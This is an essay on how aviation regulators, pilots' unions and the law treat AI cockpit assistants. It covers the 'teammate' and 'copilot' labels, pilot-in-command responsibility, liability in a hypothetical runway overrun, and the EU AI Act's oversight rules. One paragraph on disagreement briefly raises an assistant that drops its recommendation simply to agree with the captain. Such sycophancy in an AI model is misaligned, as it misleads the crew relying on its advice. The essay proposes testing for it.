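Some researchers objected to calling machines teammates long before language models. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people's trust in teammates depends on. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), prefers "supertools", which extend people's abilities while leaving them in control.

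*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a newer alternative, in which people act as "handlers" of autonomous, opaque AI systems. The word suggests a police dog handler, who relies on the dog's nose without knowing how it works, learns from long practice when the dog is unreliable, and answers for what it does. This fits a trained model better than "tool" does, because a pilot can't inspect the model's reasoning as an engineer can inspect an autopilot's rules. But a handler spends years with one dog, and an airline pilot may have to work with a new version of the software after every update.

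*AI, Trust, and Teaming* also criticises the European Union's AI Act for demanding "trustworthy" AI without analysing what it means to trust a machine. EASA also uses the word, calling its whole framework "AI trustworthiness", while the FAA deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI and writes about safety assurance, meaning the evidence that a risk is acceptable.

### The "copilot" metaphor

Many developers call their products copilots. DLR has flown a "digital co-pilot", and EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot. Pilots can quickly tell from the name what the product is for. *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, a Halldale article about the roadmap, concludes from the FAA's principle that an AI cannot be called a co-pilot.

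Calling an AI a crew member suggests more than any current system can provide. A first officer holds a licence, which the authorities can suspend, and can refuse to take off, take command if the captain collapses, and give evidence afterwards. The first officer also shares the danger, so a captain who hears "I'm happy with that runway" knows that the speaker will be on board when the aircraft lands on it. The same sentence from a language model may sound just as reassuring, even though the model shares none of the danger.

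EASA has noticed this danger even though it describes people and AI as teams. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list human attachment to the AI and the loss of skills among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment, and show that the agency is moving over-reliance into its human factors guidance. A regulator can evidently ask for such teamwork and still treat emotional attachment to the machine as a hazard.

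### What the label changes

Part of the dispute is only about words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a software copilot that waits for the pilot to acknowledge a warning. The code would be the same whether a NASA researcher called this crew resource management or an FAA engineer called it a requirement for an alerting system.

A system can also have a great deal of authority without anyone having to decide whether it is a crew member. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses risk models developed through machine learning, according to the FAA. Pilots must normally follow its instructions when they conflict with a controller's.

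Whether AI is called a crew member or a tool matters more for how a system handles disagreement. Under the NASA proposal, the machine would compare the pilot's idea with its own and yield to a better argument. The FAA tells pilots that they can't reason with AI. Language models can now respond to objections, so this is out of date as a description of what is technically possible, but it is still a sensible warning. A model that withdraws its recommendation when the captain objects may be responding to the captain's facts, or it may simply tend to agree with people. Testers could find out which by giving it good and bad objections in equally confident language.

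Training would also depend on whether pilots treat the AI as a crew member or a tool. They would practise sharing plans and voicing disagreement with a crew member, but would study a tool's modes and malfunctions, which the FAA considers essential. Airlines could teach both, as Sarikaya and colleagues propose, but simulator time is limited. Practice with the AI's characteristic failures should probably come first, because pilots already know how to voice disagreement but need to learn when to disagree with the AI.

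The two regulators would also examine a system differently. The FAA wants to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation does not have. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with the effect on safety as an additional criterion. Under EASA's approach, a manufacturer would have to settle who decides what before working out much of the evidence it needs. This order seems better for a cockpit assistant, even if the boundaries between EASA's levels are unclear.

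### The pilot in command and the minimum crew

The law does not depend on any of these labels. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command bears direct responsibility for how the aircraft is operated and has the final say over it. ICAO's Annex 2, the international rules of the air, makes the pilot in command responsible for following those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not" and gives that pilot final authority over the aircraft. Neither text has an exception for decisions that software suggested or carried out.

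The FAA's statement that responsibility shifts to the designer should be read as covering only whether the system works as certified. The captain remains responsible for the flight, including the decision to rely on the system. Neither's responsibility reduces the other's, and after an accident both may have failed in their duties.

Two kinds of rule determine how many pilots an airliner needs. The certification rule, 14 CFR 25.1523, requires the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation, considering each member's workload and access to the controls, but does not specify a number. An appendix lists the work to be counted, such as navigation, communication and command decisions, along with the possible incapacitation of a pilot where the operating rules require two. The operating rule for US airlines, 14 CFR 121.385, sets the minimum at two pilots. European rules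 also require two for commercial jet flights at night or under instrument flight rules.

An AI that reduced workload could help a manufacturer argue for a smaller crew under the certification rule, even if the AI never counted as a crew member. Flight engineers lost their place in the cockpit in much the same way, to equipment that everybody regarded as a tool. The operating rule protects the second pilot's position, whether or not pilots call AI a tool, and regulators would have to change that rule before an airline could fly with one pilot.

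The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* gives another reason to keep authority with a person. It describes pilots as the "moral compass" of flight operations, who make sure commercial pressure never compromises safety. Pilots' unions have an interest in saying this, but the concern is real. Somebody has to decide how a diversion assistant weighs fuel costs and missed connections against a longer runway. If the airline chooses the weights, the captain receives the company's preferences presented as neutral advice, and may not be able to tell.

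### One wrong recommendation

Suppose that an American airliner on a flight from Paris has a hydraulic fault that weakens its brakes. An AI assistant recommends an airport with a 2,500-metre runway, calculating that the aircraft needs 2,200 metres to stop based on an hour-old report that the runway is dry. Since then, heavy rain has left standing water, and the aircraft now needs 2,900 metres. The first officer has listened to the airport's recorded weather broadcast, which mentions the water, but says nothing when the captain accepts the recommendation. The aircraft runs off the end of the runway, and a passenger is badly hurt. Existing rules would apply to this hypothetical accident.

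Accident investigators would examine the accident first. They would not decide who is to blame, because the sole purpose of their investigation under ICAO's Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents. They could criticise the assistant's data, the display and the missing cross-check all at once.

The captain was the pilot in command and had the final authority to choose another airport. The AI's recommendation would explain the decision, but the captain would still be responsible for it. The FAA could take action against the captain's licence if it considered the decision careless. Its judgment would depend on what a competent captain would have checked, what the screen showed about the age of the report, and how much time there was. The first officer could face similar questions about the broadcast.

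The airline would probably pay the passenger. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the carrier liable for injuries in an accident without proof of fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights, or roughly $200,000. Above that, the airline has to pay for proven losses unless it can show that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. The passenger therefore doesn't have to establish whether the AI, its maker or the captain caused the overrun. Regulations also require the airline to train its crews and give them usable procedures, so investigators would ask whether anyone had taught these pilots to check the assistant's runway data.

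**The manufacturer** had to show before certification that the system performed its intended function and that its failures were acceptably unlikely given the harm they could do. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, the behaviour of cockpit equipment must also be "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew, and the design must let them intervene. The airline could sue the manufacturer to recover some of what it paid, and the passenger could sue over a defective product. They would then dispute whether using an old report without a warning was a defect. A new European product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

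Small changes to the facts would shift much of the blame, whether or not the assistant is marketed as a teammate. If the screen had shown "runway report 61 minutes old" in amber, the captain would be more to blame. If the maker had known from earlier flights that the assistant used old reports and had told nobody, the maker would be much more to blame. If the airline had told its crews to accept the top-ranked airport unless they could justify another, it would have trouble blaming the captain for accepting it.

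The outcome is harder to predict with a Level 2B system that chooses the airport and turns towards it before the captain approves. The captain's mistake would then be failing to override a decision rather than accepting bad advice. As pilot in command, the captain would still be legally responsible, but it would be less fair to hold him or her to the same standard. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame as part of a car absorbs the impact of a crash, even if that person had little control over what the system did.

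Trained models also make it harder to prove what went wrong. Engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, and the FAA acknowledges that this link breaks when a system learns its behaviour from data. It adds that a model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable through the usual failure analysis. An old runway report is easy to find in the records afterwards, but if the model had the right report and still ranked the wrong airport first, its maker might be unable to explain why, and a claimant might struggle to show what was defective about the model.

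A jury has already divided the blame for an accident in which pilots relied on a computer's answer. In December 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia, tried to select a radio beacon called Rozo by entering "R", its identifier on their charts, into the flight management system. The computer instead offered Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the crew accepted it without checking. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed, killing 159 people. American later sued Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and Honeywell, which made the computer, to make them share the cost of compensation. In 2000, the jury in Miami put 75% of the fault on the airline, 17% on Jeppesen and 8% on Honeywell.

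The jury divided the blame without any theory of machines as teammates. It held the airline mainly responsible for its pilots' failure to check, but found that the suppliers had contributed. One verdict does not set a rule, and another jury might divide the blame differently if a system recommended a choice in confident sentences.

### What people in aviation want

Pilots' organisations want captains to keep their current legal position and the control that goes with it. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by the European and international pilots' associations, holds that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that people should keep "full control and accountability in all operations". That is compatible with EASA's Level 1 but not with Level 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority. The position is at least consistent, because it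 would never leave pilots accountable for decisions they did not control. But if applied strictly, it would rule out systems like Auto GCAS, because the pilots who most need that system are not in control when it acts.

In 2024 and 2025, EASA surveyed a wider group of aviation professionals about the ethics of AI systems in hypothetical future scenarios (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). EASA's summary, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, reports that respondents had ethical concerns about the use of AI and emphasised the need for regulation and oversight.

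A survey like this is better at showing what worries people than at predicting what they will do. Respondents had to imagine systems they had never used, and the diversion trial by Zhang and colleagues showed that what pilots say in a discussion can differ from what they do in a simulator. People who say they would want to supervise an AI closely may not do so after dozens of uneventful flights with it. The call for regulation is more informative because the rules would make work more demanding for the people asking for them.

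### What the European texts would require

The European Union's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI systems to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law for this purpose. EASA started this work with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency also wants the notice to prepare for future requirements on AI-based assistance and on teaming between AI and people.

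Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped write the framework for human-AI teaming included Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and the FAA. The FAA therefore helped draft the framework while telling its own industry not to think of AI as part of the crew. This suggests that the two agencies agree more about engineering than about terminology.

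Four of the subjects in these texts bear directly on the runway example.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and decide not to use its output. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants regulators to ask whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in both normal and abnormal conditions. The maker of the diversion assistant would have to show that captains dealing with a hydraulic fault actually check the runway report, rather than just write in the manual that they do.

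Users should be given enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation calls for. A captain with a few minutes to decide needs to know how old the runway report is more than how the model ranks airports.

The EU AI Act requires that a person can disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and can interrupt the system. EASA treats override together with alerting, training and recovery, which makes sense because a captain who rejects the airport the system suggests still needs another one. Overriding a system that only gives advice is easy, but if the system has already turned the aircraft, the crew also need to know what it will do after they intervene.

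EASA asks how the organisations involved will detect declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. It also lists "data drift", where incoming data begin to differ from the data the model learned from. If other crews had noticed old runway reports and corrected them without telling anyone, good monitoring would have detected the corrections and raised a warning. An airline that collects only accident reports and formal complaints would miss them.

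The September paper also proposes a principle for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An airline that used AI to prepare landing data would have to decide whether it was verifying the output or relying on it, since a quick glance at the result is not independent verification.

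Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts). mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, an unofficial essay, describes the human as still "predominantly responsible" at Level 2B and the AI as in charge at Level 3. That leaves open who would answer for a Level 3 decision. EASA's September paper lists this among the questions authorities should ask applicants but does not answer it. The FAA's answer would be the designer and the maintainer, unless the law provides otherwise.

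### Which texts are binding

Neither of EASA's two proposals binds anyone yet. The table shows their position in September 2026, when EASA last described them.

| Text | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024 | Binding law, but its high-risk requirements reach aircraft only through aviation rules |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | July 2024 | A plan for developing methods and guidance |
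| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a single project |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | A proposal; the consultation closed in February 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | A draft; the period for comments ended on August 12, 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Not among the publications that EASA listed in September |

The second NPA matters most for airlines because it is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference list the aircrew licensing regulation among those affected, along with the rules for air traffic controllers and aerodromes. Until this work is complete, European airlines have no AI-specific rule on how to train pilots to supervise a cockpit assistant.

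A manufacturer can still face binding requirements for a particular product. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover. The FAA also works out criteria project by project and can record them in special conditions. The first cockpit assistants may therefore enter service under terms negotiated between one company and one regulator, before either agency has a general rule. Pilots would keep their final authority and responsibility under 14 CFR 91.3 or its equivalents elsewhere.
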